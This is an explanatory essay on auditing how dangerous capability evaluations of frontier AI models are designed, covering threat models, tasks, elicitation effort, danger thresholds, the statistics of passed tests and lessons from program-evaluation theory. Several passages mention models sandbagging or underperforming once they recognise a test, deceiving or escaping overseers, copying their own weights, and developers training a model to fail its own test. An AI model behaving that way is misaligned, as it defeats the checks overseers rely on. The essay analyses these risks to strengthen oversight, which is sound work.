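# Auditing the Design of Dangerous Capability Evaluations: Who Chose the Threats, Tasks, Effort and Thresholds

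## What dangerous capability evaluations are and what is decided before they run

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. For example, a developer might test whether a new model can break into a computer network on its own or give a novice real help towards a biological weapon. The developer then uses the results, along with other evidence, to decide whether to release the model and with what safeguards.

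*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes dangerous capability evaluations, which measure what a model could do, from alignment evaluations, which measure whether it is inclined to use its abilities harmfully. A model that normally refuses to discuss weapons may still hold the relevant knowledge, and a determined user may find a way round the refusals, so good behaviour in ordinary use is weak evidence about what the model could do. The paper suggests treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses it or that it is misaligned (roughly, that it pursues goals its developers did not intend). Extreme harm here means something like tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or political and social disruption on a similar scale.

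In these tests, a low score is the desired result. A model *solves* a task when it succeeds at it. It *passes* the evaluation when its result stays below the *danger threshold*, the result at which the developer treats it as having the dangerous capability. To *rule out* a capability is to conclude from test results that the model lacks it. *False reassurance* occurs when a model passes despite having the capability, and the developer may then release it with too little protection.

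### Domains and kinds of test

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report on its member AI developers' practices, lists three main domains of testing: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; sophisticated cyberattacks; and AI research that a model carries out by itself. Some developers also test for loss of control, meaning a model's ability to deceive its overseers or escape their oversight. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), a literature review, gives the example of a model that can copy its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) to a new server.

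In 2023, Shevlane and colleagues had a longer list of nine capabilities, including persuasion and political strategy, neither of which is among the Forum's domains. So a good deal of narrowing has already happened before a developer plans a particular test.

The tests vary a lot in cost. Question benchmarks are the cheapest. They are fixed sets of questions with known answers, which software can mark quickly. One common example, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, covers knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that might interest an attacker. Agent tasks give the model tools and a goal. In tests reported in *Gemini* (2023), Google gave its first Gemini models a command line and set them capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking exercises with a hidden piece of text to find. The strongest models solved entry-level challenges, but all the models struggled with tasks that needed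 longer exploration and planning.

In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from the model and judge what they get. An *uplift trial* compares how well people do a task with and without the model. This comes closest to what a developer wants to know about misuse, since it measures the model's effect on people's performance. But it is slow and needs enough participants to distinguish a real difference from chance.

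Another problem with benchmarks is *saturation*, the point at which models score so high on a test that it no longer distinguishes between them. TIME cites GLUE, a language-understanding benchmark from 2018 that researchers considered solved a year later. They wrote a harder version, SuperGLUE, in 2019, and models matched human performance on it within two years. Each time a safety benchmark saturates, somebody has to choose new tasks.

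### A short history

In early 2023 ARC Evals, a small team that later became the nonprofit METR, tested whether GPT-4 and Claude could acquire resources and spread copies of themselves, before OpenAI and Anthropic released the models widely. That May, Shevlane and colleagues, who came from several AI companies, universities and nonprofits, proposed that developers build such tests into every decision about training and release. Later that year Anthropic issued its Responsible Scaling Policy, one of the first *safety frameworks*, which are developers' published policies on which capabilities they test for and what they do when a model reaches a threshold. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have since published their own. In 2024, according to *ANCHOR* (2026), a paper on auditing AI agents, Phuong and colleagues tested Gemini models for persuasion and deception, cybersecurity, self-proliferation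 and self-reasoning. By then governments had also set up testing bodies. Christina Knight told Lawfare that the US AI Safety Institute came out of the Biden administration's executive order on AI. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI listed the US and UK institutes and three private organisations among those that had tested its models.

These bodies are *outside evaluators*, meaning private, nonprofit or governmental organisations other than the developer that test a model or review the developer's tests. Until recently they often tested the final version of a model shortly before its public release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). That changed in the autumn of 2026. On September 29 the heads of six companies signed a White House accord that is voluntary and creates no new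 regulatory requirements. It calls for internal controls, an independent auditor or evaluator, and oversight by a committee of the board, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Two weeks later Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team, and in November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company.

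At the end of 2026, test results inform release decisions, and some outsiders can observe closely. This arrangement still depends on the companies' consent, as Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) noted in July. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reported open questions about the state of the science and the field's independence.

### From threat to release decision

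Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model could help someone make a biological weapon. That question is too broad to test until the developer has made *four design choices*: threat model, task set, elicitation effort and danger threshold. The developer is meant to settle all four before the result is known.

The first step is to write the *threat model*, a description of who could cause which harm with the model, by what route and with what resources. Developers usually write it with specialists, who draw on past attacks and on guesses about what future models will be able to do. Suppose the team chooses a person with some scientific training, no laboratory experience and a modest budget, who uses the model as an adviser. The rest of the evaluation will then be designed around that person. If the model would mainly help an experienced virologist, the evaluation could miss that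 even if it were run flawlessly.

The threat model also determines how skilled the evaluators need to be. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, point out that evaluators who want to rule out misuse must be better than the attackers at getting dangerous work out of the model. They think evaluators can probably outdo amateurs at this, but might not outdo a state with its own specialists.

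Next the team needs a *task set*, meaning the questions, exercises or trials that stand in for a threat that can't responsibly be tested directly. One common approach, which the Frontier Model Forum calls a bottleneck assessment, starts from the step that experts think stops most would-be attackers. If they believe that step is hands-on laboratory work, the team might test whether the model can help novices carry out harmless procedures that need the same skills. A finding that the model helps little is evidence of safety only if the experts were right about the bottleneck and the harmless procedures resemble the dangerous ones closely enough.

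Somebody then decides how much effort to put into *elicitation*, the work of bringing out a model's full ability through prompts, tools, repeated attempts, computing budget or further training. The same model can look weak after one plain prompt and much stronger after a week of work by a skilled team. Shevlane and colleagues recall that GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step could raise its performance significantly. A tester also has to check that a low score reflects lack of ability, because the model may have refused to answer or underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. If the developer plans to release the model with internet access or other tools, a test without them measures a weaker system than the public will get.

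The last choice is the danger threshold. Safety frameworks mostly state thresholds in words, such as the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy a weapon. A test produces a number, so somebody has to decide what score, or what gap between novices with and without the model, amounts to "significantly help", and the framework's wording leaves plenty of room for that decision. The choice of statistic can matter too, because a threshold set on the average and one set on the best attempt could give opposite answers for the same runs. In *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached none of the company's critical capability levels. On the AI research tasks, its average performance was below the human baseline, but in two cases its best performances beat human experts' best solutions.

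The team then runs the test. Analysts compare the result with the threshold, consider whatever else they know, and pass their judgement to the people who decide on release. If the model has crossed the threshold, the developer can add safeguards, restrict access, or hold the model back; some frameworks require a further risk assessment once safeguards are in place. A result below the threshold may also lead to action. For example, after Google saw a significant rise in Gemini 2.5 Pro's cyber abilities, it began testing more often and speeding up its protective measures. Finally, the developer publishes results in a *system card*, the report that accompanies a new model.

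Real evaluations are messier than this. The Forum describes threat modelling as iterative, and developers often begin with cheap comparisons and save laboratory trials for models that look worrying. A new model that scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than an older model judged safe may never go through those trials. In that case, the older model's score has served as the danger threshold, even if the developer doesn't call it one.

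### Design provenance

*Design provenance* is the record of who made each design choice in an evaluation, when and why they made it, and what stake they had in the result. Checking this record is separate from checking whether someone ran the test correctly.

Suppose a developer gives a model 100 biology questions and treats 80 correct answers as the danger threshold. The model gets 62. An outside team repeats the test, confirms that the marking was right and that the questions had not leaked into the training data, and gets 61. The test was run correctly, and the model scored below the threshold. But the questions cover textbook knowledge, which an attacker could look up anyway, and the threshold was 60 until a manager on the product team raised it the week before the test. Repeating the test would reveal neither fact. To find them, the outside team would need drafts of the test design and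 records of who made each decision, when and why.

None of this presumes bad faith. The manager may have had a good argument for 80. Developers also have a strong claim to design their own tests. Shevlane and colleagues write that there is "no substitute for internal model evaluation", because a company's researchers know the model best and have the deepest access to it. But the same company usually wants to release the model. Shevlane and colleagues suggest an internal evaluation team that is independent of the model's builders and reports directly to the organisation's leaders. The Frontier Model Forum also recommends some separation between evaluators and builders. A record of provenance would show whether a given company did this and whether it made any difference to the choices.

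Auditing an evaluation's design is part of *metaevaluation*, the evaluation of an evaluation's design, conduct and use. Some of this already happens. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* lists reviews of its methodology as one of three forms of outside work, alongside independent evaluations and probing by subject experts. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the scope and quality of the company's internal tests. The pilot covers alignment evaluations rather than dangerous capability evaluations, but it does review how the tests are designed.

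Finding out who made the four choices, and what difference they made, requires several kinds of evidence. Theory can show what a pass would prove under stated assumptions, and research on the evaluation of public programmes gives reasons to expect trouble when the party under evaluation picks the measures. Neither can establish what happened at a particular company. Safety frameworks and system cards are more direct evidence, but they record only what the developer chose to write down. Surveys of many such reports can show how often the information is missing, though a developer that gives no reason for a choice may still have had a good one. Testing one model repeatedly while changing the tasks or the effort is the closest thing to an experiment on design. Trials with people measure uplift directly, but only for the selected participants and tasks. The history of a threshold can show whether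 it changed before or after an awkward result. Outside evaluators may see drafts and internal data that nobody else does, though within limits. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

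## What a passed evaluation can prove

A developer that treats a passed evaluation as proof of safety is arguing that a dangerous model would have solved the tasks, this model didn't, and so this model isn't dangerous. The logic is valid, and an outsider can usually check whether the model solved the tasks. The problem is the claim that a dangerous model would have solved them. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* quotes one developer that makes this claim openly in its report. The developer describes consistent success on a set of hacking challenges as "likely a minimum requirement" for giving meaningful help with cyber operations, so it treats the challenges as a way to rule out the risk.

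### The assumptions behind a pass

Barnett and Thiergart say that evaluating even an existing model takes strong assumptions about threat modelling, proxy tasks and elicitation.

On threats, the evaluators must have thought of the routes to harm that matter. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) show how a developer might argue this for cyberattacks. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. Theirs starts from the easiest attacks, because a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. This works for attacks that resemble past ones. They concede that evaluators may not be able to foresee what to test for novel attacks, and propose monitoring after release instead. Barnett and Thiergart expect this problem to get worse, since models learn from very different material than people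 do. For example, a language model also trained on genomic data might spot a biological threat that experts miss.

The tasks must also be good proxies for the real threat. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that testers can't watch an amateur build a bioweapon with AI, but they can see whether the model helps the amateur pass a multiple-choice test on making a pathogen. Passing that test is far from building a weapon. Even within hacking, code style or a bit of irrelevant information can change a model's success rate, as Gekker, Segal and colleagues point out in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025). They ask how a designer could verify that a suite contains enough similar tasks for failure on all of them to imply failure elsewhere, but they don't have a general answer. Scoring can hide ability too. A model that completes 90% of a procedure and then makes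 a mistake scores zero on a pass/fail test, although a human partner might easily finish the job.

Barnett and Thiergart are most pessimistic about elicitation. They know of no principled way to tell whether testers have got the best performance out of a model. Since more work may always bring out more ability, as it has in hacking tests, they hold that evaluations can establish lower bounds on ability but not upper bounds. If a model fails a task, that proves only that these testers, with these tools, didn't get it to succeed.

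*Safety Cases* (2024) sets a stricter standard for an argument from inability. The model must fail even after developers fine-tune it (train it further on examples) to do the tasks, and there must be reason to believe that fine-tuning reliably brings the ability out. The model must also stay incapable as it learns or changes after release.

### Why misuse is the easier case

Barnett and Thiergart think a developer could in principle justify these assumptions for misuse, because evaluators only have to get more out of the model than attackers can. Evaluators can use a version of the model without safety training, or fine-tune it for the skill they are worried about. An attacker who can reach the model only through the developer's website can do neither. But evaluators lose this advantage if someone steals the model's weights or the developer publishes them, so a misuse evaluation depends partly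 on the developer's security. In 2024, though, Barnett and Thiergart considered it extremely likely that existing evaluations missed important threats or elicited too little capability.

With autonomous harm, evaluators have to outdo the model itself, because a misaligned model acting on its own might use abilities that no tester found, or recognise a test and underperform. Fine-tuning may counter this where people can supply examples of success, such as known software vulnerabilities, but nobody can write examples of a kind of attack that no human has thought of. Timing is also harder, because a developer can test for misuse after training and before release, but a misaligned model could do serious damage during training or internal use, before the tests are finished.

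How badly a model fails matters for both kinds of harm. Barnett and Thiergart warn that a model that barely fails every component of a dangerous task might still learn the missing skill from material in its prompt. Failing badly after serious effort is stronger evidence that a model lacks the capability, though they would not call even that an upper bound.

### Models that don't exist yet

Developers also use evaluations to judge whether it is safe to train the next model. They look for precursor capabilities, weaker abilities they expect to appear before the dangerous one. Barnett and Thiergart say this requires two further assumptions: that measurable precursors exist, and that evaluators will detect them before the dangerous capability arrives. Both depend on a large enough gap in difficulty between the precursor and the dangerous capability. If the gap is small, a model may gain both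 between two scheduled tests. There may be no gap at all, for instance if one improvement in elicitation unlocks both at once.

*Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) places all dangers on a single scale of severity and estimates how dangerous a model is from the highest level that any test detects. Because tests can miss dangers, this estimate is a lower bound. If the tests are equally sensitive across the scale, the chance of missing that a model has crossed a threshold is exp(−*kd*), where *k* is the sensitivity and *d* is how far past the threshold the model has gone. With *k* = 1, evaluators miss 37% of models one unit past the threshold and 90% of models a tenth of a unit past it. So a pass is least reliable for a model that has only just become dangerous, which is when a warning would be most useful. A single scale is a big simplification,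 since skill in biology and skill in hacking needn't increase together.

### An illustration with four factors

A simple model shows how these assumptions combine. It is an illustration, and the numbers are invented.

Suppose that a model really is dangerous. The evaluation catches it only if four things go right:

- *c* is the chance that the threat model covers the threat this model poses.
- *v* is the chance that the tasks are valid stand-ins for that threat.
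- *e* is the chance that the testers elicit the ability.
- *t* is the chance that the danger threshold is low enough for the result to count.

Each is the chance given that the ones before it went right. Barnett and Thiergart's assumptions correspond to *c*, *v* and *e*. The model needs *t* as well because a developer can do everything else properly and then set the threshold too high. The chance of catching the dangerous model is

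*s* = *c* × *v* × *e* × *t*.

With values of 0.8, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.75, *s* is 0.336. The evaluation therefore misses about two in three dangerous models, even though none of the four values looks very low.

Now suppose that the model has a 20% chance of being dangerous before testing, and that the evaluation wrongly flags 5% of harmless models. Out of 1,000 such models, 200 are dangerous, and about 133 of those pass. Of the 800 harmless ones, 760 pass. So about 133 of the 893 models that pass are dangerous, which means a pass lowers the probability of danger only from 20% to about 14.9%.

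| Values | *s* | Chance of danger after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.336 | 14.9% |
| Elicitation raised to 0.95 | 0.456 | 12.5% |
| Elicitation left at 0.7, the other three perfect | 0.700 | 7.3% |
| All four at 0.95 | 0.815 | 4.7% |

*s* can never exceed its smallest factor, because the other factors are at most 1, so a developer can't make up for a poor threat model by spending more on elicitation. If *c* is 0.3 and everything else is perfect, the chance of danger after a pass is 15.6%, slightly higher than with the mediocre starting values.

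A result above the threshold is much more informative. With the starting values, it raises the probability of danger from 20% to about 63%.

This model assumes that a flawed test never catches a dangerous AI model, though it might catch one by luck. If flawed tests flag dangerous AI models at the same 5% rate as harmless ones, the answer changes little, from 14.9% to 14.2%.

A more serious problem is that people rarely estimate each factor assuming the earlier ones went right. If the four starting values were instead estimated separately, the chance that everything went right could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.7, depending on how the errors are related. The lower figure is 1 minus the sum of the chances that each factor went wrong (0.2 + 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.25). At 0.05, the evaluation flags dangerous and harmless models equally often, so the developer learns nothing from a pass.

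Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied this method and simple multiplication to a seven-component fragment of Goemans and colleagues' cyber template. By either method, each component needed a confidence of about 99.3% for the whole to reach 95%. They also noticed that a more thorough argument, with more steps, tends to look weaker. Four steps at 0.8 multiply to 0.41 and eight to 0.17, but dividing the same work into smaller steps shouldn't make an evaluation worse. Someone who splits a step in two has to give each half a higher number (about 0.89 for a step worth 0.8), and people may not do this. So the four-factor model is more useful for finding an evaluation's weak point than for producing a probability for a system card.

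### How many failed tasks are enough

Even a well-designed test can be too short. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks and solves none. If its true success rate on such tasks is *p*, the chance of failing all *n* of them is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives a one-sided 95% upper bound of

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

If a model fails all ten tasks in an evaluation, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is about 26%. A model with that success rate would fail ten such tasks in a row about 5% of the time. Someone who used it on five such tasks would succeed at least once about 78% of the time.

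The formula is familiar in medicine. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive it for small drug trials in which no patient suffers a particular side effect, and they warn against concluding that the treatment is harmless. For samples above 30, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the approximation 3/*n*, so if a model fails all 300 tasks, the bound is about 1%. It also advises reviewers to ask how thoroughly investigators looked for side effects, and a similar question is useful for capability evaluations. The bound applies to the model's success rate on those tasks with that elicitation. If the elicitation was poor, running more tasks makes the estimate more precise but doesn't show what the model could do with better elicitation.

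In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied tests of this kind to published evaluation data. They found that several widely cited conclusions that a model lacked a capability rested on too few trials to support the accompanying policy claims. They also propose checking results as they come in and stopping once the evidence is sufficient, which takes up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is truly absent.

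These calculations assume that the tasks are independent. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, notes that designers often write many prompts from a few templates. With 25 prompts per template and a modest correlation of 0.1 between their results, 520 prompts provide roughly as much information as 150 independent ones. In the extreme case, ten near-copies of one hacking task provide only as much information as one task, and the upper bound rises from 26% to 95%.

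### Running more than one suite

An obvious remedy is to test the same capability in several ways. *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (2015) distinguishes complementary arguments, which need all their premises, from alternative arguments, in which either premise alone supports the conclusion. The four factors are complementary, but a second test suite adds an alternative, so a mistake in one suite need not invalidate the conclusion. Gekker and colleagues recommend some overlap between tests because a capable model may fail a particular test for no apparent reason.

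How much this helps depends on whether the suites share their mistakes. With the starting values above, two suites with independent errors catch 56% of dangerous models, and ten catch 98%. Suppose instead that the suites all use the same threat model, with *c* = 0.8, but are otherwise independent. Two suites then catch 53%, and ten catch just under 80%. Adding more can never raise the figure above 80%, because in one case out of five none of the suites tests for the threat that matters.

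Shared mistakes are likely in practice. Barrett and colleagues say that separate parts of a safety case may depend on each other because they share staff, budgets and research insights. The model under test can also cause shared mistakes. If it recognises that it is being tested and underperforms throughout, every suite will underestimate its capabilities, and Kaur argues that combining their results can't correct this.

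General benchmarks also appear to overlap a lot in what they measure. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance across ten benchmarks and 156 models. In *One Capability or Many?* (2026), a single component accounted for 79.4% of the variance in another set of scores. These were not dangerous capability tests, and correlated scores are not the same as correlated mistakes. Still, if a new benchmark ranks models in the same order as the old one, passing both is not much more reassuring than passing one.

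The same finding is also partly reassuring. If abilities tend to rise together, a test for the wrong threat may still flag a model that is dangerous in some other way, and the four-factor model then overstates how much gaps in the threat model matter. Relying on this would be risky, though, because *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) identifies three pairs of benchmarks whose total scores move together even though separate abilities better explain the answers to individual questions.

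### Evidence short of proof

Even so, a pass has some value. Kaur argues against dismissing it and calculates when a clean result is strong evidence. Suppose a test with 520 independent prompts is used to judge whether a model produces harmful output 1% or 0.5% of the time. A clean result cuts the odds of the higher rate by a factor of nearly 14. If the rates are instead 0.01% and 0.005%, the same result changes the odds by less than 3%. Kaur doesn't claim to know which rates apply to weapons of mass destruction, but if they are very low, enlarging the benchmark is not a practical solution.

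A test provides more evidence the better it distinguishes dangerous models from acceptable ones. In Kaur's example, one run of a red-teaming campaign that succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones provides as much evidence as about 4,400 prompts from a benchmark where the harm rate is 1 in 1,000. To find out whether a campaign is that good, testers need to run the same procedure on a positive control, a model they know has the capability, and measure how often they detect it. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the detection rate.

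In the four-factor model, a positive control checks the tasks, the elicitation and the threshold together. It can't check the threat model, because somebody has to think of a capability before they can build a control for it. It will also make the evaluation look more reliable than it is if the control performs at full ability and the real model underperforms on purpose.

Evaluations can also improve a decision without settling it. Goemans and colleagues accept that some claims in their template could be false, but argue that writing the argument down still makes the reasoning more rigorous and exposes specific disagreements. Even Barnett and Thiergart value test results as shared reference points for decisions about regulation and the pace of development.

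How much reassurance a developer needs depends on how bad a mistake would be. Under Kaur's decision rule, a developer that considers releasing a dangerous model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay should release only when the odds of danger are 1 to 100 or lower. With a 20% prior chance of danger and a 5% false alarm rate, the evaluation would have to catch about 96% of dangerous models. Each of the four factors would then have to be about 0.99, so even the version with all four at 0.95 falls well short. The developer would need other evidence, for example that its safeguards hold up against determined users.

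## What program-evaluation theory says about who designs a test

Program evaluation is the study of whether social programmes, such as job training or extra lessons for poor children, do any good. It grew quickly in the United States after 1965, when the Great Society laws required evaluations of some federal programmes for the first time, as House recounts in *Evaluation's Conflicted Future* (2022). Its theorists soon ran into a problem that auditors of capability evaluations also face. The people who run or pay for a programme often have a say in how it is judged, and their choices can determine the result before anyone collects data.

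### Who decides what to look for

In the early 1970s the philosopher Michael Scriven proposed *goal-free evaluation*, in which the evaluator works without knowing the programme's official goals. A go-between, called the screener, removes mentions of the goals from documents and keeps staff from talking about them. The evaluator observes what happens to people in the programme and compares it with what they need. This is meant to help the evaluator notice effects that nobody planned, and if the programme is meeting its goals, that should show up anyway.

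Imagine a reading programme that takes children out of science lessons. An evaluator who knows that the goal is better reading will probably test reading. One who doesn't know might talk to more teachers and learn that the children have fallen behind in science.

A developer could do something similar by giving some testers the model but not the list of capabilities in its safety framework. Their findings would help check the threat model, which positive controls can't do. But the idea transfers only partly, because a social programme has usually had some effects by the time the evaluator arrives, whereas a model's abilities may appear only when somebody tries to bring them out. The testers would still have to guess where to look. Goal-free evaluation also has no standard procedure, so it is hard to tell whether one has been done well. Youker and Ingraham searched the literature from 1972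 to 2012 and found only about twenty evaluators who had reportedly tried it.

The sociologist Carol Weiss was more interested in how particular programmes come to be evaluated. In a 1973 passage quoted by Brouselle (2026) in *Context Matters*, she describes three ways politics enters evaluation. Political decisions create the programmes, and evaluation reports have to compete with other political considerations. Less obviously, choosing what to evaluate is itself a political statement, because it marks some programmes as doubtful and leaves others unchallenged. *RE: Neutrality-impartiality-independence*, a post on the Eval Forward forum summarising Weiss's article, gives the example that new programmes typically face more pressure to be evaluated than established ones.

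An auditor who applied Weiss's approach to a dangerous capability evaluation would begin with what the developer doesn't test. Persuasion and political strategy, for example, are missing from the Frontier Model Forum's main domains. There may be good reasons for this, such as the difficulty of measuring political harm, but to judge them an auditor would have to know who left the two capabilities out and why. Weiss also observed that most evaluations recommend small changes to a programme, which the people who commission the evaluations can accept. Similarly, a developer may ask its evaluators which safeguards a model needs but not whether to build the next model.

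Hiring outsiders doesn't necessarily fix this. Kushner's *The administrative capture of evaluation* describes how governments have gradually absorbed evaluation over the past 30 years. Sometimes administrators do the evaluation themselves, and sometimes they dictate how and for what purpose someone else does it. An outside AI evaluator whose contract fixes the threats and tasks works under the same kind of control, since it can report honestly on the design but can't change it.

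### Whether a test can answer the question

In the 1980s Huey Chen and Peter Rossi criticised "black box" evaluations, which measure a programme's outcome without examining how the programme is supposed to produce it. In *theory-driven evaluation*, the evaluator writes down the assumed chain of causes and then measures the links as well as the outcome. If the outcome is disappointing, these measurements help show whether the theory was wrong or the staff didn't carry out the programme properly.

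One waste-reduction programme, for example, collected residents' rubbish less often in the hope that they would produce less. Its evaluators found that residents produced as much as before and stored it at home between collections. The programme had run as planned, but one of the causal assumptions behind it was false.

A biological weapons evaluation also depends on a chain: a novice asks the model for help, the model gives correct answers, the novice understands them, the laboratory work succeeds, and the novice couldn't have managed it without the model. A multiple-choice test covers only the correctness of the answers. If the developer had to write out the whole chain, an auditor could see which links the developer had tested and which it had assumed. The auditor could also ask whether a low score came from a lack of ability or from a fault in the testing, such as a broken tool.

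A neat diagram can mislead, though. Trevisan and Huang (2003), in *Evaluability Assessment*, pass on a warning that real programmes often loop back on themselves and may fit more than one theory. This is a serious limitation for AI misuse, because an attacker can skip a step that the evaluators consider essential.

Joseph Wholey developed *evaluability assessment* in the 1970s to check whether a programme was ready to be evaluated. Trevisan and Huang explain that he did so because many evaluations of federal programmes had given officials little useful information. Some programmes had goals that nobody could measure, or no apparent logic connecting their activities to those goals. Sometimes it was hard to tell which official was responsible. An evaluability assessor reads the programme's documents, interviews the people involved, and judges whether the programme could plausibly achieve its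 goals. The assessor may then recommend a full evaluation, changes to the programme, or no further action.

In Georgia, assessors examined an alliance of six research universities that was meant to help the state's economy, though significant results took 7 to 15 years to appear. The universities saw the alliance as a way to increase research, while businesses saw it as a source of marketable products. Evaluating it on any one measure would have meant taking a side in this unsettled disagreement.

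Safety frameworks allow the same kind of disagreement. If a threshold depends on whether a model "significantly" helps a novice, an assessor could ask the company's biologists, policy staff and executives separately what result would meet it. If their answers differed widely, the evaluation wouldn't be ready, however good its tasks were. The assessor would also ask whether any result could change the release decision, since Wholey wanted to know in advance how likely managers were to use the findings.

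Wholey's method saves money by postponing evaluations that would be useless. Postponement is risky with a new model, because "we can't test for this yet" can easily become "we found no evidence of it", even though the developer hasn't ruled the capability out.

### What happens once the score matters

In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), the psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more people rely on a number for social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more likely it is to distort the activity it is supposed to track. This became known as *Campbell's law*.

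In one of Campbell's examples, schools in Texarkana hired contractors to teach children who were behind and paid the contractors according to the children's gains on a test. The contractors taught the answers to specific questions on the final test, and defended this by saying that the agreed goal was to raise scores on that test. Campbell took such cases seriously but admitted that the evidence was mostly anecdotal, so his law is better as a reason to check a number than as proof that somebody has tampered with it.

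A danger threshold creates this kind of pressure. If crossing it means a delay or expensive safeguards, everyone whose work depends on the release has a reason to prefer a lower score. For instance, a developer might train a model to refuse or fail the kinds of questions in the developer's own biology test, while leaving the underlying knowledge available to anyone who asks in another way. To check for this, an auditor would ask whether the people who trained the model had seen the test tasks, and whether the model did much worse on those tasks than on new ones that needed the same skill.

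Campbell also compared Chicago's vote counts with its census figures. He thought people were right to trust the census more, even though it had few safeguards against fraud and elections had elaborate ones, because jobs, money and power had long depended on votes. By the same reasoning, exploratory results that no release decision depended on may be more trustworthy than the official ones, so an auditor should ask for both.

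### Evaluating the evaluation

Scriven introduced the term *metaevaluation* in 1969 and applied it to a design for evaluating educational products. Stufflebeam (1974), in *Meta-Evaluation*, developed the idea into a method for reviewing an evaluation's goals, design, conduct and results, so the review can start before there are any results.

One of Stufflebeam's examples shows why that is useful. A $250,000 government-sponsored study of programmes for disadvantaged students required the evaluators to collect data from students in July and August. The evaluators came from outside education and had forgotten that most students don't attend school in the summer. Anyone who knew schools could have spotted the mistake from the schedule.

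Stufflebeam usually looked at an evaluation's budget before its technical plan, since even a good plan can't be carried out without money. This is also a good way to audit capability evaluations. A developer's report might describe an ambitious elicitation effort, but the staff hours and computing budget would show how much of it was possible.

Stufflebeam generally wanted insiders to review an evaluation while they were working on it, and outsiders to judge it afterwards. The insiders' notes could then provide much of the outsiders' evidence. This is a strong argument for recording the design choices in capability evaluations as people make them. An outsider who arrives after the release can't easily reconstruct why a team rejected a harder task set six months earlier.

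One objection to metaevaluation is that someone would have to evaluate it too, and so on without end. Stufflebeam accepted this but assumed that one level of review was enough in most practical situations.

Another of Stufflebeam's cases is the first year of Title I, a multibillion-dollar federal programme for disadvantaged children. The US Office of Education let each school district design an evaluation to suit its own needs and, to avoid political trouble, didn't require any common measures. It then tried to combine thousands of local reports into one for Congress, and Stufflebeam calls the result "a disaster and an embarrassment to all concerned". The evaluations may have been useful locally, but Congress couldn't learn from them what the programme as a whole was achieving. If every AI developer chooses its own tasks and thresholds, a government that wants to know how dangerous current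 models are will have much the same problem.

The Joint Committee on Standards for Educational Evaluation, a coalition of American and Canadian professional associations, has since written common standards for the field. The third edition of JCSEE's *Program Evaluation Standards*, from 2010, contains 30 of them, and three concern accountability:

- E1, on documentation, says that evaluations should fully document their negotiated purposes and the designs, procedures, data and outcomes that followed.
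- E2, on internal metaevaluation, tells evaluators to apply the standards to their own design, procedures, information and outcomes.
- E3, on external metaevaluation, tells sponsors, clients, evaluators and others to encourage outside reviews.

Kevin Welner's work at Colorado, which House describes, is an example of external metaevaluation. Think tanks often publish education studies without scholarly review, so Welner developed a way to have independent reviewers critique these studies as soon as they appear and to send the critiques to the media.

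Under E1, a developer would have to document the evaluation's purpose as well as what the team did. Design provenance requires somewhat more, including who proposed each choice, what they rejected and what they stood to gain. Another standard, P6, partly covers what they stood to gain, since it requires evaluators to identify and address conflicts of interest openly. A developer could meet E3 by "encouraging" an outside review without giving the reviewers the records they need.

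Stufflebeam (2012), in *Program Evaluations Metaevaluation Checklist*, turns each standard into ten checkpoints and scores an evaluation by how many it meets. An evaluation that scores "Poor" on certain standards, including the one on justified conclusions, should fail whatever its other scores. This rule suits capability evaluations because good elicitation can't make up for a poor threat model. Adopting such standards might not improve AI testing, however. Watts, Castillo and colleagues (2023), in *The Program Evaluation Standards in Evaluation Scholarship and Practice*, note that after four decades there was little evidence of how far the standards had influenced program evaluation.

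House recalls Scriven's principle that no organisation should rely entirely on one of its own units for judgements about that unit. House also recalls a warning that independent evaluators tend to lose their independence over time, which is why Scriven wanted arrangements to renew and replace them. A developer that gives an outside team a desk and employee-like access gains a better-informed critic, but it also has to consider how long the same people should stay.

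### When finding nothing is good news

Most of this theory comes from a field where the sponsor hopes to find an effect. A government that has paid for a training scheme wants to hear that it worked, so it is harmed if the evaluation uses too few people or a crude measure and misses a real benefit. A developer that tests for dangerous capabilities usually hopes to find nothing, and a test that is too small or crude may miss a real danger and let the developer release the model sooner.

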